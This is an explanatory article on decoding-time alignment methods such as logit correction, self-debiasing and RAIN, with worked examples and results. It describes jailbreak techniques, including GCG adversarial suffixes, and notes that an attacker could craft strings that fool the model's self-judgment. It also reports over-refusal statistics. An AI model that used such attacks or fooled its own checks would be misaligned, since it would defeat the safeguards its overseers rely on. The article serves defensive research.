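# Adjusting Token Probabilities During Decoding to Reduce Misaligned Output from Language Models

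## How a language model chooses a token and where a correction enters

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and a simple procedure then picks one and appends it to the text. Developers usually make such a model safe and helpful by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged. Instead, it adjusts the probabilities after the model computes them and before a token is picked, lowering them for tokens that lead towards harmful, abusive or otherwise unwanted text and raising them for other tokens. The model being corrected is called the base model, whether or not it has already had safety training.

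### From logits to a chosen token

Generation starts from a prompt, for instance a user's question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write the probability of an answer of $T$ tokens as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(w_{1:T}\mid W_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1},W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the prompt, and $w_{1:t-1}$ is the prefix, the part of the answer already written when the model chooses token $t$. Generation ends when the model chooses a special end marker. Since every factor depends on the prefix, an early token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so an answer that opens with "Sure" continues differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

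The network's raw output at each step is a list of logits, one unnormalised score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit $z(v)$ and dividing by the total:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

Suppose a user has asked for something harmful and only three tokens could open the answer: "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave them unchanged.

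Greedy search always picks the most probable token, here "Sure". Wang and colleagues note that such deterministic rules tend to produce repetitive, unnaturally predictable text, so many systems instead draw the token at random according to its probability. The system can adjust how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the example to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens it to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Two common filters remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$, "Sure" and "Sorry" together reach 0.91, so "Well" is removed and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27.

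Each list of logits takes one forward pass, a run of the model over its input. If the model had to process the whole text again for every new token, long answers would be very slow. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how serving systems avoid this. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt and stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. In the second phase, decode, it processes only the newest token, reads the stored vectors for everything before it, and adds one new pair per layer. This store, called the key-value cache, reduces the computation for each token but uses a lot of memory. Li and colleagues put it at about 40 GiB for a 128K-token prompt on a model of the Llama 3.1 70B type.

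The cache affects every correction method because its contents are valid only for one model and one exact prefix. A second model that scores the text needs its own cache, and so does the base model if it processes the text again under a different prompt. Much of the difference in compute between methods comes from how many of these extra passes they make per token.

### The general correction

Most of the methods change the logits by one addition:

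$$\text{new logit}=\text{old logit}+\text{guidance strength}\times\text{alignment score}$$

The alignment score $s(v)$ measures how well the text would fit the alignment goal if token $v$ came next. The guidance strength $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts relative to the base model's logits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule with the log-probability in place of the logit. The logit and log-probability differ by a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the softmax yields the same result. In terms of probabilities, the addition becomes a multiplication, so the new probability of $v$ is proportional to $p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}$.

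Give "Sure" a score of −1, "Sorry" a score of +1 and "Well" a score of 0.

| Token | Logit | Alignment score | Probability, no correction | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | 1 | +1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| "Well" | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At strength 1 the logits become 1, 2 and 0, so "Sure" and "Sorry" swap probabilities. At strength 2 the logits become 0, 3 and 0. The logit for "Well" is unchanged, but its probability falls because "Sorry" takes up so much of the total.

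The correction's effect also depends on how the token is chosen afterwards. Greedy search always picks "Sure" while $2-\lambda$ exceeds $1+\lambda$, which holds for strengths $\lambda$ below 0.5, and always picks "Sorry" above that. Under random sampling, the probability of "Sorry" rises gradually as $\lambda$ increases.

As with logits, only the gaps between scores matter. If all three tokens scored −1, their probabilities would not change. A judgment of the prefix alone ("this answer is going wrong") is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice of token through this formula. It has to be used another way, such as to set $\lambda$ or to send generation back to an earlier point.

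### Where the formula comes from

The exponential looks arbitrary, but it is the exact solution of a reasonable problem. One wants a new distribution $q$ over the next token with a high expected score. One also wants $q$ to stay close to the base model's distribution $p$, since the base model's fluency and knowledge are in $p$, and a method that chased the score alone would pick the single highest-scoring token whether or not it made sense. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, set up this trade-off token by token. Up to a constant, their objective is

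$$J(q)=\lambda\sum_v q(v)\,s(v)-\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first sum is the expected score and the second is the KL penalty. Moving the score inside the logarithm gives

$$J(q)=-\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It only needs dividing by its total, $Z=\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}$. Write $p'(v)=p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}/Z$ for the result, and the objective becomes

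$$J(q)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p')$$

$Z$ does not depend on $q$, and by Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best $q$ is therefore $p'$, the corrected distribution in the table. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training models on human preferences, follows the same steps for whole answers. It weights the penalty by $\beta$, whereas the version above weights the score by $\lambda$, so $\lambda=1/\beta$.

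In the example, the expected score without correction is −0.42. A correction of strength 1 raises it to 0.42, with a KL divergence of 0.42 from the model's original distribution. Strength 2 raises it to 0.86, with a divergence of 1.04. The second unit of strength improves the score about half as much as the first and adds more divergence.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach

The derivation assumed that each token had a score, but in practice a reward is normally assigned to a finished answer. An answer that opens with "Sure" may go on to give dangerous instructions or to explain why the request is dangerous, and nobody can tell which from the first word.

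The same algebra applied to whole answers gives $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a complete answer and $r$ its reward. To generate an answer from $\pi^*$ token by token, a system needs the next-token probabilities that $\pi^*$ implies. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing them requires, for each candidate token, a sum over every possible completion of the answer. The number of completions grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten tokens still to write, there are $10^{50}$.

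Rearranging the sum shows what a practical score has to approximate. The exact addition to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r}\right]$$

where the average runs over the completions that the base model would write after $v$. Mudgal and colleagues replace it with something easier to learn, the plain average of the reward over those completions, and train a separate network (a prefix scorer) to predict it. With a perfect scorer this solves the token-by-token problem exactly, but it is a different problem from the whole-answer one. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0, while token B leads to +2 or −2 with equal chance. The plain average is 0 for both, so the token-by-token rule treats them alike. The whole-answer solution at strength 1 adds about 1.3 to the logit of token B, because later corrections would steer the text into the good branch.

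Chittepu and colleagues call their score a heuristic when a system applies it token by token, and claim an exact interpretation only for methods that choose among complete answers. Other methods use a cruder approach, applying a reward model meant for complete answers directly to prefixes, where its scores may be arbitrary.

Scoring every token in the vocabulary at every step would be very slow, so Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, make a further approximation and score only the base model's $k$ most probable candidates. Rashid and colleagues do the same with ten candidates. If every token that could begin a safe response falls below the cut-off, the correction cannot select one, however strong the guidance. Hu and colleagues also apply the correction only at steps where the base model's probabilities are spread over several candidates.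 They report that correcting between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best balance of alignment and computation.

### Four sources of the score

What mostly separates one method from another is where the alignment score comes from.

The alignment score can come from the base model itself. A system can ask the model whether a text is harmful, or compare the model's predictions under two inputs. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) describes one such comparison, ROSE, which contrasts the model's output under a positive prompt with its output under a negative one. Wang and colleagues give the general form of these contrasts as $\mathrm{softmax}(z^+ + \alpha(z^+ - z^-))$, where $z^+$ are the logits in the desired direction and $z^-$ are the logits to move away from. This is the general correction with $z^+-z^-$ as the alignment score and $\alpha$ as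 the guidance strength. Self-evaluation needs no second model, but the score will not reflect any harm that the base model fails to recognise.

A reward model is a network that scores answers. It is trained on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. It can be much smaller than the model it guides. For example, Rashid and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a reward model about a twentieth of its size.

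A safety expert is a second language model trained to answer safely. A token's score is then roughly how much more probable it is under the expert than under the base model. DExperts, an early method of this family that Dong and colleagues list under toxicity, adds an "anti-expert" and combines the logits of all three models. The models must share a vocabulary so that their logits can be compared token by token, and in practice they often come from the same series.

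The last source is an outside grader, usually a strong general-purpose model that reads a draft and returns a score. Researchers widely use such models to evaluate finished answers. A score for a finished draft can't be used directly to compare candidate tokens, so a method that relies on one has to convert it, for example into a value for the guidance strength.

### Why correct at decoding time when one could retrain

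One advantage of retraining is that the developer does it once, and each later answer takes no more computation than before. Mudgal and colleagues describe the choice as one between efficiency and flexibility. A retrained model runs fast but is fixed to the reward it was trained on, whereas developers can change the strength or goal of a decoding-time add-on from one request to the next.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds four reasons against retraining. Retraining takes a lot of computation, needs carefully collected data, can overwrite knowledge the model already had, and is impossible for outsiders to do to a proprietary model. The last reason is weaker for the methods discussed here, because they need the logits, and a company that withholds its weights may withhold those too. Pan and colleagues concede that corrections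 during decoding are often unusable on closed models. These methods also save only some of the computation and data, because somebody still has to train the reward model or the safety expert, although a small one takes less computation to train than the base model and can serve several base models.

Correcting the output during decoding slows every answer. The correction also stays outside the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Pan and colleagues argue that training-free methods cannot draw on large collections of alignment data and may therefore fail on unfamiliar attacks.

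Some evidence suggests that retraining a model works better than correcting its token probabilities during decoding. Chittepu and colleagues compared both approaches on two 3-billion-parameter models with 1,024 test prompts. For the Llama model, Safe-RLHF, which retrains the weights under an explicit safety constraint, gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Dedicated reward and cost models rated all the token-level methods less helpful but also less harmful than the uncorrected model. The models tested were small, and the ratings depended on the judge. The method of Mudgal and colleagues scored much better when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Rashid and colleagues found a narrower gap. On a summarisation task, their token-level method reached an average reward of 2.36, against 2.41 for a model retrained by reinforcement learning, a difference well inside the margin of error.

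### Jailbreaks, attack success and false refusals

Many experiments on these methods involve jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model give an answer it was trained to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a fictional scene or translating it into a rare language. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, specifies that a refusal or a safe redirection does not count as a successful attack, even if the model writes a long reply.

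The method used to judge which answers are harmful can outweigh every other factor in the results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks in low-resource languages on three open models. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model following a detailed scoring guide. Keyword judges typically look for stock refusal phrases, so they count a garbled or useless reply that lacks one as a success.

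Nguyen and colleagues also warn that repeated sampling can bring out unsafe answers after an initial refusal. This can happen because the exponential in the correction formula is never zero, so a bad token becomes less likely but not impossible. In the example at strength 2, "Sure" keeps a probability of about 0.05, and a user who tries twenty times has a roughly 60% chance of getting it at least once. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used a single sample per prompt, so its results cannot reveal this effect.

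A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so evaluations also need the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Some papers call it the false positive rate or over-refusal. In the three-token example, the same scores that protect against a harmful request would also make "Sorry" more likely in response to a harmless one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures the rate on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a standard test set that also contains 200 unsafe prompts. *DoubtProbe* counts only outright refusals, not cautious answers that still help.

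The choice of prompts matters as much for measuring refusals of harmless requests as the choice of judge does for measuring attacks. *FalseReject* (2025) tested the same models on five such sets of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct refused 3.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 8.8% in XSTest, and 48.1% in the paper's own set.

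## Self-debiasing: the model predicts its own bad continuation

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) took the alignment score from the base model itself. Language models learn from web text that includes racist, sexist and violent passages, and they reproduce some of that content. They asked whether the same training also teaches a model to recognise such text. If it does, a system could use that knowledge to make the model less likely to produce such text.

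### Self-diagnosis

The models in these experiments had no training in following instructions and could only continue a text, so the question had to take a form that an answer would naturally continue. For the sentence "I'm going to hunt you down!", the input is the sentence in quotation marks, then "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", then "Answer:". The method compares the probabilities of just two possible next tokens:

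$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_M(\text{Yes}\mid q)}{p_M(\text{Yes}\mid q)+p_M(\text{No}\mid q)}$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ is the attribute being checked (a threat), and $q$ is the whole input, including the question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the result is 0.75, even though 92% of the probability is on other tokens.

To test this, Schick and colleagues labelled text with Perspective API, a public classifier that estimates the probability that a text contains each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit content, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each attribute, they took 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, half with the highest Perspective scores and half with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%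 accuracy, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion, reached 87.3%. Accuracy on borderline sentences is probably lower, since the test sets leave out sentences with intermediate scores.

The labels are also imperfect. On toxicity, GPT2-XL's answers correlated at 0.64 with Perspective's scores, about the same as the 0.65 that an earlier study found between human annotators and Perspective. The wording of the question mattered too. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely hurt almost every model's performance, and small models failed when the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it.

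Self-diagnosis only works on text that already exists. A system could generate several texts and discard the bad ones, but that wastes computation and fails if the model keeps producing bad text. The correction during decoding therefore uses a different input, without the Yes/No question.

### The algorithm

At each step, the system does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the text so far, $x$, and obtains a probability $p(w\mid x)$ for every token $w$.
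2. It runs the same model on the same text with a lead-in placed before it, such as "The following text contains a threat:". This gives a second probability, $p(w\mid x_{\text{bad}})$.
3. It subtracts the second from the first: $\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x_{\text{bad}})$. A negative $\Delta$ means that the lead-in made the token more likely.
4. It multiplies the plain probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$ if $\Delta(w)$ is negative, leaves it alone otherwise, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
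5. It picks a token and appends it to both texts.

This is the general correction with $\min(\Delta,0)$ as the alignment score and $\lambda$ as the guidance strength.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 on the plain text and 0.35 after the lead-in, so $\Delta=-0.15$. At $\lambda=10$ the multiplier is $e^{-1.5}\approx0.22$, which lowers the token's probability to 0.045. At $\lambda=100$ the multiplier would be $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003, but Schick and colleagues set a floor of 0.01, so the probability falls only to 0.002. If no other token has a negative $\Delta$, rescaling raises these probabilities to 0.053 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.0025 at $\lambda=100$.

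They added the floor to keep perplexity, their measure of text quality, finite. Without it, the computer rounded some very small probabilities to zero, and a single zero on a correct token makes perplexity infinite. The floor also limits the effect of raising the strength. The example token already reaches the floor at $\lambda=50$, so doubling the strength to 100 affects only tokens with a smaller gap.

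The method has little effect on rare tokens because $\Delta$ is the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. If the lead-in raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold increase, the multiplier at $\lambda=10$ is still 0.91. The correction is also weak where the base model is nearly certain. The lead-in can add at most 0.05 to the probability of a token that starts at 0.95, so at $\lambda=10$ the token keeps a probability of at least 0.92 if the other tokens go unpenalised. This may explain one of the paper's examples of failure, in which the prompt quotes a threat from a police report. GPT2-XL continued it with a repeated death threat, and the corrected model at $\lambda=10$ wrote the same words.

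To correct for several attributes at once, the system runs one lead-in for each and uses the lowest $\Delta$ for each token, so a token loses probability if any lead-in makes it more likely. Correcting for one attribute takes two forward passes per token, and correcting for all six attributes takes seven passes. Each of the seven texts also needs its own key-value cache. Processing them in one batch shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

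### Results on GPT2-XL

The main test used 1,225 prompts from the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. These prompts lead a wide range of models to write highly toxic text. GPT2-XL added 20 tokens to each prompt, with the correction covering all six attributes. A continuation counted as showing an attribute if Perspective gave that attribute a probability of at least 50%.

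| Guidance strength | Average rate over six attributes | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.4% | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 29.5% | 21.4 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, and lower is better. A value of 17.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17.5 equally likely tokens. The weakest correction removed about a quarter of the unwanted text with almost no effect on perplexity. The strongest removed more than half and raised perplexity by 22%.

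Two simpler approaches did no better than self-debiasing at strength 50 or above. Banning 403 words lowered the average rate to 27.2%, but also blocked harmless uses of those words. Training GPT2-XL further on 10,000 inoffensive documents lowered it to 32.8%. Adding self-debiasing at strength 10 reduced these rates to 22.2% and 25.0%, so it removed some text that the other two approaches had missed.

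Three crowdworkers then judged each continuation for 100 of the prompts. At strength 100, the average attribute rate in their judgments fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. Perspective flagged nearly twice as much of the uncorrected text, but its rate also fell by about half, from 43.8% to 19.7%. The workers rated the corrected text slightly more fluent and coherent than the original, so the rise in perplexity did not visibly harm the text over 20 tokens. The lead-ins take their descriptions from Perspective's definitions, and the workers saw the same descriptions, so both measurements show only that the method reduces what those definitions cover, which may differ from what other readers find offensive.

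Schick and colleagues also tried the method on social stereotypes, using three models that fill in missing words. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired, nearly identical sentences, to measure how often a model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely. The ideal is 50%. The share fell from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa, the most biased of the three, and by 3 to 4 points for the other two. But it rose in all three models for pairs about sexual orientation. Schick and colleagues suggest that the lead-in fits these pairs badly because both sentences may be discriminatory. One pair consists of the claims that gay men can't be trusted and that straight men can't be trusted, and a lead-in that describes the text as discriminatory makes both more likely.

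### Why provoke the bad text

Schick and colleagues argue against the seemingly simpler method of putting "The following text is not racist:" before the prompt and letting the model continue, partly because language models of the time often handled negation poorly, so a request for text without threats could produce threats. Separate bad predictions also make it easier to combine several goals, since the system only has to take the lowest $\Delta$.

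Their main reason for not directly asking the model for non-racist text is that the request would change the probability of every token. People usually say a text is not racist because someone might think it is, so a sentence about the weather is unlikely to follow. A model trained on human writing will likewise shift its probabilities towards text connected with race. Self-debiasing uses the lead-in only to find tokens to penalise. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 without the lead-in, and the lead-in raises neither, the first remains exactly three times as likely as the second.

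This protection covers only the tokens that the lead-in does not make more likely. The authors report that the method often penalises harmless words, which accounts for the higher perplexity. The method also evaluates each token using only the text before it, so it may reject a word that the rest of the sentence would have made harmless. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, helps somewhat. The authors tested the method only in English and on a few models, and warn against using it as the only safeguard in a real application.

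### Does the model understand the lead-in?

The method assumes the model understands what the lead-in describes. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (*Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, 2023) tested this by changing the lead-ins. They used GPT-2 Large, about half the size of GPT2-XL, at strength 100. If the lead-in's meaning matters, one describing "polite, respectful, or reasonable language" should make the system penalise polite words and so increase toxicity.

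Toxicity fell instead. The original lead-ins reduced the average attribute rate from 22.2% to 9.7%, and the opposite ones reduced it to 13.0%. Lead-ins containing random letters still reduced it to 15.8%, about half the reduction from the original lead-ins. The original descriptions worked best, so their meaning contributes, but much of the reduction comes from something else.

A possible cause follows from the formula, although Morabito and colleagues did not test it. Any lead-in shifts the probabilities a little, and the largest absolute shifts tend to fall on tokens that were already likely. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, many of the likely tokens are toxic. Penalising likely tokens more or less at random would then reduce toxicity, but also make the text less natural.

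They also found that an update to Perspective changed the average rate for self-debiasing at strength 10 from 28.6% to 16.2% on the same test. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of Perspective.

### Effect on later models

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, an early independent comparison of five ways to reduce stereotypes, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) judged self-debiasing the strongest. It had little effect on the text quality of the smallest GPT-2, raising perplexity only from 30.2 to 31.9, while one of the other techniques more than doubled it.

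Self-debiasing harmed newer models much more. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a sentence. One StereoSet score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one. With the correction for gender bias, this score fell by 3.5 points for GPT-2 medium, 36 for Gemma 2B and 39 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3 8B it fell by 40 points, from 95.8% to 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

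There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. *BiasEdit* proposes a competing method and uses self-debiasing as a baseline. The damage also varied widely, with Llama 3 losing only 2.5 points under the correction for racial bias, so unsuitable settings may account for part of it. But the results don't support the idea that a lead-in and strength chosen for GPT-2 will work on other models. They also weaken the evidence that the method reduces bias in these models. As Meade and colleagues point out, a model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score, so a model can appear less biased by becoming worse at language.

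The GPT-2 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards and had no safety training, and the test prompts were unfinished toxic sentences, not requests to an assistant. We can't use the 17.6% attribute rate from those conditions to predict how often a current chat model would comply with a harmful request.

Later work also made the base model predict a bad continuation and steered away from it. ROSE, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) built for chat models, replaces the lead-in with a system prompt that tells the model to be harmful, and subtracts logits instead of comparing probabilities. The subtraction applies to every token, so ROSE does not guarantee that unpenalised tokens keep their relative probabilities. It takes two forward passes per token, because a single reverse prompt covers all kinds of harm. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods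 for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes such reverse prompts as a common way to obtain the prediction to steer away from. Separate methods kept the Yes/No question, using it to have larger models judge their own drafts.

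## RAIN: the model judges its draft and goes back

Self-diagnosis requires a text to judge, but a model partway through an answer has written only the beginning of one. In *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) addressed this by having the model write ahead, judge the draft, and return to an earlier point to try something else. "Auto-regressive" means that the model produces each token from the ones before it. RAIN does not change the base model's logits. It uses the self-evaluation only to choose which of several sampled continuations to keep, so it is a search method and not a case of the general correction.

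### The search

RAIN works on short blocks of tokens. The text accepted so far is the root of a tree, each possible next block is a branch, and further blocks branch off from those. For every block $X$ the system stores the probability $p$ that the base model gave it, a value $v$ (the average score of all drafts that pass through it) and a visit count $n$. To choose one block, it repeats four steps:

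1. Starting at the root, it follows the block with the highest selection score, then the best of that block's successors, until it reaches a block that has none.
2. It shows the base model the draft up to that point and asks whether the assistant's response is harmful, with two options, (A) and (B). "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" −1. It asks again with the options swapped and averages the two, so a model that always picks (A) produces a score of 0.
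3. It updates $v$ and $n$ for every block on the path, and partly for similar alternatives to those blocks.
4. It samples several new blocks to follow the draft, attaches them to the tree, and goes back to the root.

The selection score is

$$v(X)+c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(X)}$$

where $N$ is the total number of visits to $X$ and its alternatives, and Li and colleagues set $c=2$. The first term favours blocks whose drafts scored well. The second favours blocks that the base model finds probable but the search has rarely tried, and without it the search could settle on the first block that happened to get a good score.

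The partial update in step 3 saves evaluations. If the model has just condemned a draft beginning "Sure, first you", there is little point in trying "Okay, start by". A small separate network, Sentence-BERT, measures the similarity $\sigma$ between two blocks. Above a threshold, the alternative block receives a fraction $\gamma\sigma$ of a visit, with $\gamma=0.2$, and its value moves towards the new score $s$:

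$$v\leftarrow\frac{v\,n+\gamma\sigma s}{n+\gamma\sigma},\qquad n\leftarrow n+\gamma\sigma$$

Here are three rounds with invented numbers. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the model has proposed three opening blocks. The first and third have a similarity of 0.8, so a visit to one counts as 0.16 of a visit to the other.

| Block | $p$ | $v$, $n$ after round 1 | Selection score, round 2 | $v$, $n$ after round 2 | Selection score, round 3 | $v$, $n$ after round 3 |
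|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, first you" | 0.6 | −1, 1 | −0.35 | −1, 1 | −0.12 | −1, 1 |
| "Sorry, I can't" | 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0.65 | 1, 1 | 1.44 | 0.5, 2 |
| "Okay, start by" | 0.1 | −1, 0.16 | −0.81 | −1, 0.16 | −0.75 | −1, 0.16 |

In round 1, no blocks have been visited, all selection scores are 0, and the system takes the most probable block. The model judges that draft harmful. In round 2, "Sorry, I can't" has the highest selection score, and the model judges the draft harmless. In round 3, the system selects "Sorry, I can't" again and continues to one of its successors, "stop you, but". The model answers "harmless" with the options in one order and "harmful" with them in the other, so the draft scores 0 and the value of "Sorry, I can't" drops to 0.5.

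The search ends after a maximum number of rounds, or sooner if the most visited opening block has a high enough value. The system then permanently appends that block and starts a new search from the longer text. If it stopped after round 3, it would append "Sorry, I can't", although the base model gave "Sure, first you" twice the probability. The system can only keep blocks that the base model has sampled, so when all the successors of a block score badly and resemble one another, it samples an extra one.

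### Harmlessness and the accuracy of the judge

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmless. They compared it with a simpler use of self-evaluation, in which the model generates 500 complete answers and selects the one it rates best. They also measured how often the model's harmfulness ratings matched GPT-4's.

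| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless, ordinary decoding | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

With a 30B model, RAIN removed five-sixths of the harmful answers, while best-of-500 removed only a third using the same model as judge. RAIN was also much faster than best-of-500, taking about four times as long as ordinary decoding. RAIN probably does better because it judges a block by several drafts and then samples more text from the promising ones, whereas best-of-500 generates each answer without using the scores of the others. RAIN slightly reduced helpfulness in the small models but not in the larger ones.

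Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 60% and 61% for the two 13B models, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of harmful and harmless texts. Ordinary decoding with the 30B model gave harmless answers 82% of the time, so a judge that called all of them harmless would be 82% accurate without detecting any harmful ones. The improvement from best-of-500 is better evidence that the 30B model could tell some harmful answers from harmless ones, and the same test suggests that the 7B models could not.

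Li and colleagues explain RAIN's gain of about five points at 7B by arguing that a system can exploit any advantage over random guessing. Averaging many ratings makes this possible in principle, but the advantage here is tiny. If a judge with 52% accuracy errs equally often on both kinds of draft, harmless drafts average +0.04 and harmful ones −0.04, while each rating is either −1 or +1. Separating a harmless block from a harmful one by two standard errors would take more than a thousand ratings of each, compared with a handful at 81% accuracy.

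Chance may account for part of the gain. Every harmlessness figure in the table equals a whole number of answers out of 202, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, LLaMA 7B improved by ten answers. Pure luck is less likely because both 7B models improved by a similar amount. The search could also reduce harmful answers without any help from the judge. When the scores carry little information, the second term of the selection score dominates and steers visits towards blocks that already have high probability under the base model. RAIN would then act somewhat like a lower temperature, which might make harmful answers less frequent. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

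The search itself can work at this size. RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's success rate at writing positive film reviews from 62.1% to 82.1%, though recognising a positive review is presumably easier than recognising harm.

Ten human raters judged 89.5% of LLaMA-2 13B's ordinary answers harmless, and 96.6% of its answers with RAIN. GPT-4 judged slightly more harmless, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but the improvement was about seven percentage points in both evaluations.

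RAIN can be used for a different goal by changing the question put to the model. When LLaMA-2-chat 13B was asked to judge truthfulness, its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 69.2% to 74.1%. But the search cannot correct errors that the model accepts when judging its own drafts. In one published example, ordinary decoding described the magical powers of a circle of salt, and RAIN replaced this with the false claim that salt "cannot be used to create circles or other shapes."

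### Attacks on Vicuna

Li and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on Vicuna, a family of LLaMA models fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the model's gradients to optimise a separate string for each model and prompt. In the transferred version, the attacker optimises one string on the 7B and 13B models and uses it for all prompts and models.

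| Attack success rate | 7B model | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ordinary decoding | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| White-box, RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transferred, ordinary decoding | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transferred, RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The largest model again benefited most from RAIN under the white-box attack. A separate test on LLaMA-2-chat 13B suggests that the basic loop matters more than the refinements to the search. Removing the similarity update, the extra sampling and the exploration term one after another raised the attack success rate only from 19% to 27%.

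All these strings were optimised against ordinary decoding. An attacker who knew about RAIN could look for a string that also makes the model answer "harmless" when it judges the draft. Li and colleagues say they don't claim that RAIN is robust to such adaptive attacks. The 19% therefore applies only to one fixed attack, and an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

### Later methods that check and roll back

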